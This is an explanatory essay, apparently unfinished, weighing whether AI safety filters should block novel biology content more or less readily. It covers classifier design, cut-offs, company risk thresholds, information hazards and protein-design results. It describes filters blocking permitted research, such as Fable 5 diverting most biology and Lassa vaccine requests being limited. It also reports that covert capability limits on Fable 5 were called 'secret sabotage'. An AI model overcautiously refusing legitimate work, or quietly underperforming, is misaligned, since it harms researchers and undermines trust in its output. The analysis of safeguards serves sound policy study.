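# Should novelty raise or lower the scrutiny AI safety filters apply to content?

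## How safety filters work and what "new" can mean

A safety filter is an automated system that checks what people ask an AI model, or what the model writes, and can block or redirect the exchange. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, use these filters in addition to training the models themselves to refuse some requests. The filters are strictest in fields where misuse could kill many people, especially biology. Biology researchers also want help with things nobody has done before, so the companies face the awkward question of whether a filter should treat content differently because it is new.

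Suppose a university chemist has designed a protein that ought to break down a common plastic. She has not published it, no database lists it, and no known protein closely resembles it. She asks a model how to keep it stable in warm water. The request is harmless, but no rule names this protein and no training example is close to it, so the filter has to decide without a precedent. One could argue that a filter should be careful with whatever it cannot recognise, but also that work like this is what makes a powerful model worth having. In practice, the chemist may not reach the most powerful model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists "molecular design" among the requests that the company's Fable 5 model still passes to a weaker one.

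### From written rules to a decision

Most safety filters consist of classifiers, models trained to score content for danger. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company builds them. Staff first write a "constitution", a list of allowed and disallowed kinds of content. They allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model then generates many made-up requests and answers for each category, and the developers vary these by translating and restyling them. They add a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor, so that the classifier also learns what not to flag.

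The result is not a lookup table. A classifier gives a score to any text at all, including text about a protein that did not exist last month, on the strength of whatever features the text shares with the training examples. The chemist's request will therefore get a number like any other request. The difficulty is knowing what the number means. A middling score can come from content that is somewhat worrying, or from content so far from the examples that the score is close to arbitrary, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. (Separate methods for detecting unfamiliar content do exist.)

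The filter then compares the score with a cut-off. If the score is higher, the system either blocks the exchange or uses a fallback, which means sending the request to a less capable model. Otherwise, the user gets the answer without noticing the filter. In safeguard plans from October 2024, Anthropic described a classifier that updates its score while the model is writing, so that the system can step in partway through an answer.

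The usual way of choosing a filter's cut-off matters for new content. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set theirs so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use. This limits mistaken refusals on everyday traffic, which contains very few unpublished proteins. A filter could stay within that limit and still refuse a large share of the requests from a small group of specialists. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

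### False positives and misses

A filter can block harmless content, which is a false positive, or let dangerous content through, which is a miss. For a given classifier, moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. The table shows this with invented numbers for 100,000 biology requests, 100 of which are dangerous.

| Block at scores above | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed | Dangerous share of all blocked requests |
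|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 (0.1%) | 40 | 38% |
| 0.7 | 500 (0.5%) | 20 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2,000 (2%) | 8 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 10,000 (10%) | 2 | 1% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 20 additional dangerous requests and blocks 400 additional harmless ones, or 20 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 stops only six more dangerous requests and blocks another 8,000 harmless ones, or over 1,300 for each. Whether that last step is worth taking depends on how bad it would be to miss a dangerous request, which the classifier's designers cannot determine from their data. The right-hand column shows that even a fairly accurate filter mostly blocks people who meant no harm, because dangerous requests are rare.

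Published systems show the same pattern. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) describes a set of safeguards for language models in scientific research, with several levels of strictness. One setting caught 60% of the dangerous items in its test and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. The strictest level resisted attacks better but produced more false positives.

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around its biology boundary, a band of content that the filter blocks even though it is very likely benign. An unfamiliar request could easily fall in that band because no training example shows that it is benign. Our chemist's request could fall there even if nobody decided that new proteins are suspect.

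### Scrutiny and strictness

Giving new content "more scrutiny" can mean putting more effort into examining it before a decision, or blocking it more readily. Here, "scrutiny" refers only to the effort, and "strictness" refers to how readily the filter blocks. For example, a customs officer who opens every suitcase but confiscates almost nothing applies a lot of scrutiny with very little strictness.

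Current filters already separate closer scrutiny from refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents a design in which a check that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. The first check can be oversensitive because its false alarms lead to a second look, not a refusal. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic onward, while the developers had set the second stage to flag only about 0.1% of ordinary chats. That is roughly a hundred closer looks for every refusal.

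OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another arrangement, which the company reserves for higher-risk uses. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines it, then resumes if the check finds nothing wrong. With this kind of filter, the chemist might get her help after a short wait. Companies can also scrutinize content without affecting the user's answer. Anthropic's 2024 plans include slower monitoring that runs in the background and applies "a deeper level of scrutiny" than the live classifiers can.

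Strictness can also rise without closer examination. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, more conservative boundary for biology, which the company can switch on in high-risk situations. Switching it on makes the model decline a wider range of dual-use questions but does not itself add any examination of a particular question.

More strictness means more false positives, while more scrutiny means more computing, some delay and some loss of privacy. For instance, customers of Anthropic's Mythos models must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic reports that its first classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and that the newer system adds about 1%, while refusals of harmless queries fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. So a company can examine new content closely and still answer it.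 But a second check helps only if it draws on more knowledge than the first. A larger classifier trained from the same rules and similar examples may be no better at judging a protein that resembles no known one.

### Five senses of "new"

People who argue about novel content do not always mean the same thing by "novel." The chemist's enzyme is new to the world, since nobody has published it and nobody outside her laboratory could look it up. This kind of novelty matters most to science. It also underlies the worry that a model might give people a dangerous capability they could not get from public knowledge.

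Far more often, content is new only to the person asking. A school pupil who asks how a vaccine prepares the immune system is learning something for the first time, but any biology textbook explains it. Educational questions like this make up a good part of what biology filters screen.

Content of any age can also be new to a filter if it is unlike the filter's training data. A museum conservator might ask about a seventeenth-century recipe for oak-gall ink. Historians know such recipes well, but the made-up examples used to train a classifier for weapons-related content may include nothing similar.

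Other content is unusual only in form or style, such as an ordinary request for advice on pruning roses written in rhyming couplets. Developers pay attention to form because some people use odd phrasing to disguise harmful requests, which is why Anthropic varied the language and style of its training examples. This variation should help a classifier score a request on its substance rather than its style, but it can only cover styles that somebody thought to include.

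Finally, the novelty can lie in the model. Specialists have for years used dedicated software to design proteins that bind to a chosen target, so requests for such designs are not new, but a general-purpose model that can fulfill them is. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested two early versions of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI reports that these were the first models in SecureBio's tests to generate designable proteins within the task's time and computing limits. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing binding proteins from scratch, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. When a model gains an ability like this, the same request that used to produce a useless answer starts to produce a useful one. A filter tuned for the older model may then allow a request it should block, or block one it should allow.

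A single request can be new in one sense and not in another. The enzyme is new to the world but not to the chemist, who may have worked on it for two years. Once she publishes, it is no longer new to the world, but it remains unlike the filter's training data until the company retrains the classifier. The pupil's vaccine question, put in verse, is new to the pupil and unusual in form, but textbooks have long covered its content.

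A rule such as "be careful with novel content" therefore does little until somebody specifies which sense of "novel" applies. If a company applied the rule by measuring distance from the training data, the filter would block the conservator's ink recipe but could well pass a familiar-looking request that the model has only just become able to fulfil.

### Dual use, uplift and availability

Being new in any of these senses does not make content dangerous. People in this debate use a few other terms to describe danger, some of them from government policy on laboratory research.

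The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) calls legitimate research dual use when it produces knowledge or technology that someone could also deliberately use for harm. That covers a lot of biology. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

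Dual-use research of concern, or DURC, is a much smaller category. The Office of Science and Technology Policy defined it as life-science research that, "based on current understanding", can reasonably be expected to yield something that someone could directly misapply, with broad and serious consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The 2014 policy limited federal oversight to research with 15 named agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. Both the definition and the list depend on what is already known, so a dangerous result that nobody could have anticipated may not qualify. The term is still common, but a new policy replaced the latest DURC rules in July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office.

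Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with an AI system than with only the other resources available to them. If a person would succeed 10% of the time with books, search engines and colleagues, and 15% with a model as well, the uplift is five percentage points. Anthropic uses a more demanding version when it writes that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". A model that only saves an attacker some months of reading might provide a lot of uplift under the first definition, but it would not meet Anthropic's.

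Availability is how easily the user could get the same help elsewhere, and novelty affects danger most directly through it. High availability keeps uplift low. Blocking an answer that is in every textbook protects nobody, which is the usual argument for letting the school pupil's question through. That argument fails for content that is new to the world, because it has almost no availability. Other reasons for leniency can still apply. The plastic-eating enzyme is unavailable anywhere else, but it gives an attacker nothing because it does no harm.

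### Three positions

Some people want filters to be stricter with new content, because an attacker could not have found an unpublished dangerous result without the model, and there may be no defence against it yet. Others want filters to be more lenient with new content, because most of the value of research comes from new results, and filters have the least basis for calling those dangerous. A third group would ignore novelty and judge what the content could do and who is asking, with looser filters for users whose identity, institution and purpose the company has checked.

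## The case for stricter treatment of new content

The case for being stricter with new content rests on how much an answer adds to what an attacker could already do. Farmers have lived with potato blight since the 1840s, for example. Textbooks describe how it spreads, breeders sell varieties that partly resist it, and growers know when to spray. A model that explains blight therefore changes very little, even if the person asking means harm. But a model that helped someone design a crop disease no one has ever seen would give an attacker something he could not get anywhere else, and growers would have nothing ready to stop it.

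Put as steps, the argument runs:

1. Repeating public knowledge adds little danger, because an attacker could have found it anyway.
2. A new harmful capability adds danger that no other source supplies.
3. Societies build their defences against threats they know about, so a new threat may meet none.
4. Nobody can take back a dangerous result once somebody else has it.
5. A filter should therefore block new content more readily than old content that looks equally worrying.

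### What an answer adds

AI companies already measure danger roughly this way when they test for uplift. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues for comparing a model's help with the most accessible alternative, the internet. In the company's trials, some participants had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Facts that are already public should give the second group almost no advantage.

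Information can be public and still hard to use. Someone repairing a boiler from forum posts, half of them wrong, is worse off than someone with a patient engineer on the phone, even if everything the engineer says is on some forum. Anthropic makes the same point about weapons, arguing that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information and that a website cannot help a reader who gets stuck. A model can pick out the reliable accounts and supply practical know-how that is otherwise hard to get, so an answer can add danger without containing any new facts. Repeating public knowledge is less safe when it is scattered across hundreds of specialist papers than when one ordinary textbook already explains it clearly.

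A supporter of stricter treatment could reply that assembling scattered knowledge creates a new capability, which a filter should treat as new. That is fair, but it changes the meaning of "new", and the rule would then cover much content that is decades old.

The claim about new capabilities has a different limit. It applies only to harmful capabilities, so it doesn't cover the chemist's enzyme. It is a reason to expect harmful new content to have worse consequences than harmful old content, but not to expect new content to be harmful more often. That can still justify a lower threshold for blocking new content. If the harm from a miss is ten times as great, a filter should block at roughly a tenth of the probability, as long as wrongly blocking harmless content does equal damage in both cases. People who favour leniency deny that it does.

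### Defences against known threats

Many defences are designed for known threats. A vaccine prepares the immune system for a particular pathogen, a diagnostic test detects a particular one, and governments stockpile drugs for the agents on their lists. COVID-19, though not a weapon, gives an idea of the delay when the threat is new. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Western regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, in record time but after more than a million people had died.

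OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, relies on this reasoning. OpenAI warns that spreading the ability to create a new biological threat could kill millions, "with few available societal safeguards". For known threats, it warns of more likely and more frequent attacks but does not mention a lack of safeguards. On computer security, it writes that novel operations are generally the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce". In a footnote, OpenAI adds that a company may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. A developer who waited for evidence from past attacks would not act against a new kind of attack until after it had happened.

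However, novelty is an imperfect sign that a threat lacks defences. Some old diseases still have no vaccine, while masks, clean indoor air and quarantine can work against a pathogen that nobody has identified. A company that worried mainly about missing countermeasures could list the threats that lack them, including several familiar diseases. It could not list threats that nobody has thought of, so for content about those, novelty is a rough substitute for missing countermeasures.

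Defences also catch up with new threats. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes plans to identify the most concerning routes to novel weapons and recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond to them early. If that work succeeds for some threat, the lack of countermeasures becomes a weaker reason for strictness, and the company could relax the filter. A filter that is strict for this reason should therefore have a review date.

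### Information hazards

The usual term for the worry about disclosure is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Information Hazards* (2011). It means a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. The term doesn't cover false information, such as a rumour that starts a riot.

Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can be hazardous. Detailed data can be dangerous, as with the blueprint for a nuclear weapon. A general idea can be dangerous even without the details. Before 1945, for example, knowing that an atomic bomb was feasible would have been valuable to a rival government. Drawing attention to something can also be dangerous, even if it is already known, because an attacker has far more options than he can investigate.

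The hazard from ideas supports stricter treatment of new content. A filter that looks for detailed instructions could let through one sentence saying that some unexpected approach works, and that sentence might be the valuable part for a capable team. But the hazard from attention can come from information that is already public. In a 1999 memo that Wall Street Journal reporters later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had noticed biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them. None of that was secret, so Bostrom's account does not support letting through everything that is already public.

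In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), Gregory Lewis, Piers Millett, Anders Sandberg and colleagues argue that information, rather than materials, is increasingly the main security concern in biology. They recommend that scientists anticipate hazards before doing the work, consider how much a result would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. A laboratory that finds a weakness in a vaccine, for example, might tell the manufacturer instead of publishing the result or staying silent. The nearest equivalent for an AI company is trusted access, which gives vetted users answers that the general public does not get.

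Irreversibility matters most when people are unsure how dangerous something is and expect to learn more. A scientist can publish a withheld result later but cannot take back a published one. Security researchers who find a software flaw often tell the maker privately and wait before publishing; Google's Project Zero team normally gives the maker 90 days. AI safety filters have no similar arrangement for answering a refused request later. Waiting can also do permanent harm, as when a patient dies before a delayed drug arrives.

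A typical miss is less serious than a journal article that thousands of people can read, because the model answers a single user, and the chemist may never show the answer to anybody. But one reader is enough to cause harm if he is the attacker. He would still know the answer after the company closed his account.

The risk also grows when several companies decide separately what to allow. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg describe a version of this problem in a 2016 paper as the "unilateralist's curse", in which any member of a group can release something, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Suppose five companies have models capable of producing the same dangerous result, and each company's filter has a 10% chance of letting it through. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one filter fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A failure makes little difference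 if the result is already public, but the five filters may be the only barrier to a new one.

This gives the companies more reason to be strict together than it gives any one of them to be strict alone. If one of the five perfected its filter, the chance of a failure somewhere would fall only from 41% to 34%. Anthropic no longer promises to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors do, and it gives a related reason. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

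### The thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies use novelty to decide when a model needs stronger protection. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, separates "non-novel" from "novel" chemical and biological weapons production. A model reaches the non-novel threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, make or obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

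The novel threshold covers a model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would let this team take a project from design to use without recruiting the specialist it would otherwise need, one of a few hundred world leaders in the field. The weapon would have to be able to do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

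OpenAI has a similar pair of thresholds, called High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches Critical, the top level, if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also reaches Critical if it could produce a biological threat without human involvement when connected to suitable equipment. That threat can be an existing, regulated one, so Critical does not always require novelty.

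| Threshold | Whom the model helps | Kind of threat | What the company plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel | People with basic technical training | Existing weapons | Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, continual testing of the safeguards, security controls |
| Anthropic, novel | A well-funded team without a top specialist | New weapons | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses |
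| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Known threats | Safeguards against misuse before release, security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or no one if the model works alone | New threats, or regulated ones if the model works alone | No further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |

The "wider range of uses" is the part of Anthropic's plan that affects ordinary scientists most. A filter meant to stop beginners from making known weapons can focus on a narrow set of topics, but one meant to stop a skilled team from inventing new ones probably has to cover the general tools of advanced biology, because the team would be using them. Fable 5's diversion of molecular design requests to a weaker model looks like an example of this broader coverage. In its own plan, Anthropic promises only that protections at the novel threshold will be "at least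 as strong" as before. For the whole industry, it recommends stronger safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get around reliably, but it does not commit to following that recommendation alone.

OpenAI also considers added danger when choosing which risks to track. It tracks a category of risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning that it was not possible with existing tools and without advanced AI. An outcome counts as net new if it was previously out of reach for that kind of attacker, at that scale or at that cost, so a beginner making a weapon that governments have had for decades would qualify. The criterion therefore supports caution about added danger, including the danger from some very old knowledge.

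Both companies also compare their models with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic, for its novel threshold, assumes a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Under either definition, a model's help can still count as dangerous even if a rival's model already offers the same help. A fixed baseline therefore prevents two companies from each excusing a release by pointing at the other. Anthropic may still argue that its models add little to the risk from competitors' systems, but if that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report that contains it.

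Neither company has treated its definitions as settled. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The current version describes a well-funded team instead, and Anthropic revised the wording again in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern".

OpenAI's framework may change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms that the company "will evolve" the document. But the April 2025 thresholds still appear to be in force. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, lists separate tests for High and Critical biological capabilities, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the company's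 decision to rate both new models High.

OpenAI has declared a model Critical, its top threshold, only once, in computer security. The definition there also depends partly on novelty, since a model can qualify by devising and carrying out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks", according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). When OpenAI could not rule this out for its Astra model, it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI still released the model, and its *Path to Astra*, which confirmed the rating in September, described stronger safeguards for the release.

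OpenAI has also begun to measure novelty directly. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of EUREKA-Bench, an exploratory test in which a model develops new computational methods for biology. OpenAI grades each method's accuracy and novelty separately, reasoning that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is "hard to anticipate". The tasks include predicting enzyme function and protein stability, which are close to what our chemist wants help with. A high score would therefore suggest that the model could help her, but OpenAI would also treat it as a warning sign.

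### Whole models and single requests

Critics could say that these thresholds have little to do with the treatment of new content. The companies apply them to whole models, testing each one to decide which threshold it meets and choosing protections to match. Neither set of thresholds requires a filter to sort individual requests by novelty. The filter may then block a textbook question on a topic the protections cover and allow an unpublished result on another topic.

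A defender can answer that a rating of a model is a prediction about its answers. A model meets Anthropic's novel threshold only because some answers it could write would help a team build a new weapon, and the protections exist to stop it from writing them. The reasons for the threshold therefore apply to those answers too.

That answer works for new content that somebody can recognise as dangerous, but hardly anyone wants a filter to release such content anyway. The dispute is mainly over new content whose danger is unclear, such as an unfamiliar protein from an unknown user. The thresholds show that both companies take new weapons seriously and expect to need more protection as models become able to help design them, but not that either company regards unfamiliarity itself as a reason to refuse.

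### The threats attackers would choose

The other main objection is that attackers may prefer weapons that already exist. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, and it used sarin, a nerve agent from the 1930s. Whoever mailed the anthrax letters in the United States in 2001 also chose an agent that governments had known about for decades. Attackers can be more confident that a known weapon will work. Far more people could also use help with a known weapon, since basic technical training is much more common than a research team with millions of dollars. If known threats are much more likely, a company might do more good by concentrating on them.

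Supporters of stricter treatment can reply that expected harm depends on severity as well as likelihood. In an invented example, a known weapon has a 1 in 100 chance of being used over some period and would kill 10,000 people, which makes 100 expected deaths. A new weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10 million would make 1,000. But the reply is fragile because it depends on the estimated likelihood. If the chance of the new weapon being used is 1 in a million, its expected deaths fall to 10 and the known weapon is the bigger problem. Nobody has good data on which figure is closer to the truth.

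Past attacks may also be a poor guide to future ones. If attackers have stayed with known weapons because they lacked the expertise to invent others, which is the barrier Anthropic names in its threshold for novel weapons, a model that supplies the expertise could change their choice. But a model that capable would presumably help with known weapons too, and an attacker still couldn't be sure that an untried design would work.

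Unlike a police force that has to choose where to send its ten officers, a company could be strict about both kinds of threat. Most of the burden would fall on scientists who ask about advanced biology.

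## The case for more lenient treatment of new content

The case for leniency starts from the fact that a user can look up a blocked textbook fact elsewhere, but not an idea that nobody has had before. This lack of alternatives makes a harmful answer more dangerous, but it also makes a useful one more valuable. Research is valuable mainly for its new results, so a filter that is strictest with new content hinders research where a powerful model could help most.

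The loss is also hard to see. When a filter blocks a pupil's question about vaccines, the pupil can find the answer in a book, see that it was harmless and complain. Our chemist cannot know what the model would have suggested about her enzyme. Anthropic asks users to report requests that its filters wrongly block, and uses the reports to narrow the filters. Users can show that a request was harmless, but not how useful the missing answer would have been. A company that relies on complaints will therefore tend to underestimate how much is lost when its filters block new work.

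### Proteins nobody had made before

Protein design shows some of what is at stake, because each successful design is new and a laboratory can test it. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body. Designing a small protein that does this has usually taken a specialist weeks or months for each target protein.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, designed proteins to bind to 15 targets. The models ran publicly available design software with almost no human help after the first instructions, and they had to check that their designs were original. Two outside companies then made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one successful design.

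Success varied a lot between targets. For a protein called RBX1, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs worked when it handled one target at a time, compared with 3.7% of the entries in a public competition. For maltose-binding protein, a common laboratory reagent, none of the 90 designs worked.

OpenAI announced its own results in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026). GPT-6.2 worked out the proteins' three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing code, while specialist models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the success rates, including those from a second experiment in which the model rewrote parts of working antibodies.

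| What the model designed | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: small binding proteins for 15 targets | 1,320 | 354 (27%) |
| GPT-6.2: small binding proteins for 5 targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| GPT-6: new binding loops for six nanobodies, a small kind of antibody | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| GPT-6: new versions of fragments from five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The first two rows are not a fair comparison of the companies. Claude had specialist software to design the shapes, and OpenAI notes that the success rate depends heavily on how strictly the designers screen candidates and what they count as binding. More than half of GPT-6.2's 35 successes were for a single target, according to oaoage's Japanese summary, *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

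Anthropic puts the typical success rate in protein design today at 10% to 15%, and RFdiffusion, an older specialist program, achieved 19% in its original paper. A biologist with the right software and training can therefore often manage without a general-purpose model. Claude mostly saved expert time. A protein that binds is only the first step towards a drug. Still, both companies' models produced new things that worked.

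### From an idea to a capability

Nearly everyone who asks a model about biology has a legitimate purpose. Supporters of leniency expect this to be especially true of people who ask about new content, since a question about an unpublished protein usually comes from someone who works on it. That is plausible, although the few attackers skilled enough to use a new result would ask similar questions.

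Supporters also argue that text alone seldom gives anyone a capability, because most new ideas in biology fail in the laboratory. An anonymous biologist makes this case in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post written after the US government forced Fable 5's withdrawal in June 2026. The biologist argues that no amount of intelligence removes the need for slow experiments. The perfect drug for a disease may exist among 10⁶⁰ possible molecules, but nobody can find it by reasoning alone. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* similarly states that computer-only tests of protein models often have limited value because success may not carry over to the real world. The 287 GPT-6.2 designs that failed to bind had all looked good enough to send to a laboratory.

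But this argument also applies to helpful ideas. If most new ideas fail, most blocked ideas would have failed too, so the filter does less harm than it seems. The argument supports leniency only if legitimate users are better placed than attackers to do the laboratory work. They are probably better placed than a lone amateur, but not than the kind of well-funded team that Anthropic worries about.

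Failed experiments may also become less of a barrier. About a quarter of Claude's designs worked without feedback from earlier laboratory tests. Turner describes another OpenAI test, Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether experiments will support particular hypotheses. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. A model that did this well would spare its user many failed experiments, whatever the user's goal.

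### Defences are new content too

The lack of defences against new threats can also be a reason for leniency, because those defences would have to be new as well. Doctors facing a new virus need a new vaccine, even though an attacker can use an old weapon, as Aum Shinrikyo did. In Anthropic's protein test, Claude designed proteins that bind to a target from Nipah virus, which is often fatal. A filter that blocked all unfamiliar work on viruses would have blocked this work.

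Edward You, who worked on biosecurity policy at the FBI, argues in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the ways AI could improve biosecurity deserve at least as much attention as the threats. A company that counts the attacks its filter might prevent should also count the defences it might delay, though this does not mean that the filter should let through every new idea in virology.

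### What researchers say filters cost them

In 2026, a researcher working on a vaccine for Lassa fever, a viral disease found in West Africa, published an account of asking three AI systems for help. The disease had resurged in Nigeria, and the government had called for vaccine research. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave considerably more help, and the researcher then prepared vaccine candidates for laboratory evaluation. The researcher supports biosecurity safeguards, but asks what a filter achieves if it just sends people to another company's model. The researcher also warns that such limits may do the most harm in countries where diseases like Lassa fever are common.

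This is one person's testimony, and it does not establish how often such refusals happen or whether DeepSeek's help was good enough to produce a working vaccine. The case also only partly involves new content. Only the vaccine was new, since Lassa virus is well known and the researcher was following an established approach. If the filters reacted to the virus, a rule to be lenient with new content would have helped only if they could also recognise what was new about the request.

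The anonymous biologist complains that Fable 5's original filter blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. Anthropic confirms that it launched the model with almost all biology blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. Its August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. This mainly helped healthcare professionals and people with everyday health and educational questions. The filter still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design. Many of the first people to benefit could therefore have used a textbook, while researchers with new questions had to wait.

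Researchers outside biology have complained too. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research and reversed the policy after accusations of "secret sabotage". A hidden limit can do more damage to new work than an open refusal, because a researcher who gets a poor answer may conclude that her idea is bad, while one who gets a refusal knows to ask somebody else.

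### Intellectual freedom in OpenAI's Model Spec

Supporters of leniency can also cite a public commitment in OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a version that embraces intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should help people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions", however controversial the topic. US policy similarly leaves fundamental research generally open.

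OpenAI's Model Spec contains hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, and defaults, which they can. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that it imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary. It gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, which the model should write without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. By analogy, a scientist should not have to defend an odd idea before getting help with it.

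The commitment has firm limits. OpenAI's models should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb, and the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* rules out helping anyone create biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "No topic is off limits" only as a guideline that applies within the safety rules. The commitment therefore protects the discussion of ideas, such as a new theory of why proteins misfold, better than it protects working designs. A complete design for a protein is closer to detailed instructions.

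The Model Spec also describes the model, not the whole product. OpenAI treats monitoring and usage policy enforcement as separate layers, so a filter could stop an answer that the Model Spec would encourage. The commitment covers old and controversial ideas as much as new ones, so it supports leniency in general rather than special leniency for new content.

### Fiction and unusual forms

The argument about lost ideas also applies to art, because a scene that a novelist has yet to write can't be found in any reference book. Suppose she wants to tell a story through the notebook of a ship's doctor during an invented plague, with half the entries in code. A filter might well block the story because its subject sounds alarming and the coded entries look like an attempt to hide something, even though it would not help anyone start an epidemic.

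Fiction rarely needs working technical detail, because a fictional plague only has to convince readers. A model can usually write the scene and leave the science vague. Leniency should not extend to real instructions, which are just as dangerous when a character recites them. The sensible way to be lenient with creative work is to ignore how strange its form is and consider what somebody could do with the text.

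### When one misuse could be catastrophic

A critic can accept that almost everyone who asks is harmless and still want strict filters. If a single attack could kill millions of people, stopping a handful of attackers may matter more than avoiding frustration for thousands of scientists. Anthropic gave this reason for blocking nearly all biology when it launched Fable 5. It also cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and it warns that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* notes that Anthropic loosened the filter in the same period that scientists used AI to design working viruses.

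The anonymous biologist replies that imagining a catastrophe is not enough. Almost all technology is dual use, so people who want to restrict a technology should have to show that its harms are unusually large compared with its benefits. The biologist doubts that Anthropic has shown this, partly because outsiders cannot inspect its main biosecurity tests. In BioMysteryBench, an Anthropic biology test that outsiders can inspect, the biologist found several apparent errors, including a question about a human organ that used mouse genes. But the biologist concedes that the private tests may be fine. (The post's sponsor, Mechanize, sells training environments to AI companies, and the post relies on two of its essays.)

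It is unreasonable to demand proof of harm for threats that have never occurred. A stronger argument for leniency is that new content can also have enormous benefits, since a new vaccine could save as many lives as a weapon might take. Deciding whether to block a request therefore requires estimating how likely it is to contribute to the worst outcome, as well as how bad that outcome would be. That likelihood may be high enough to justify a block for some work on viruses, but it is close to zero for the novelist's notebook or the plastic-eating enzyme.

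### When a block only causes delay

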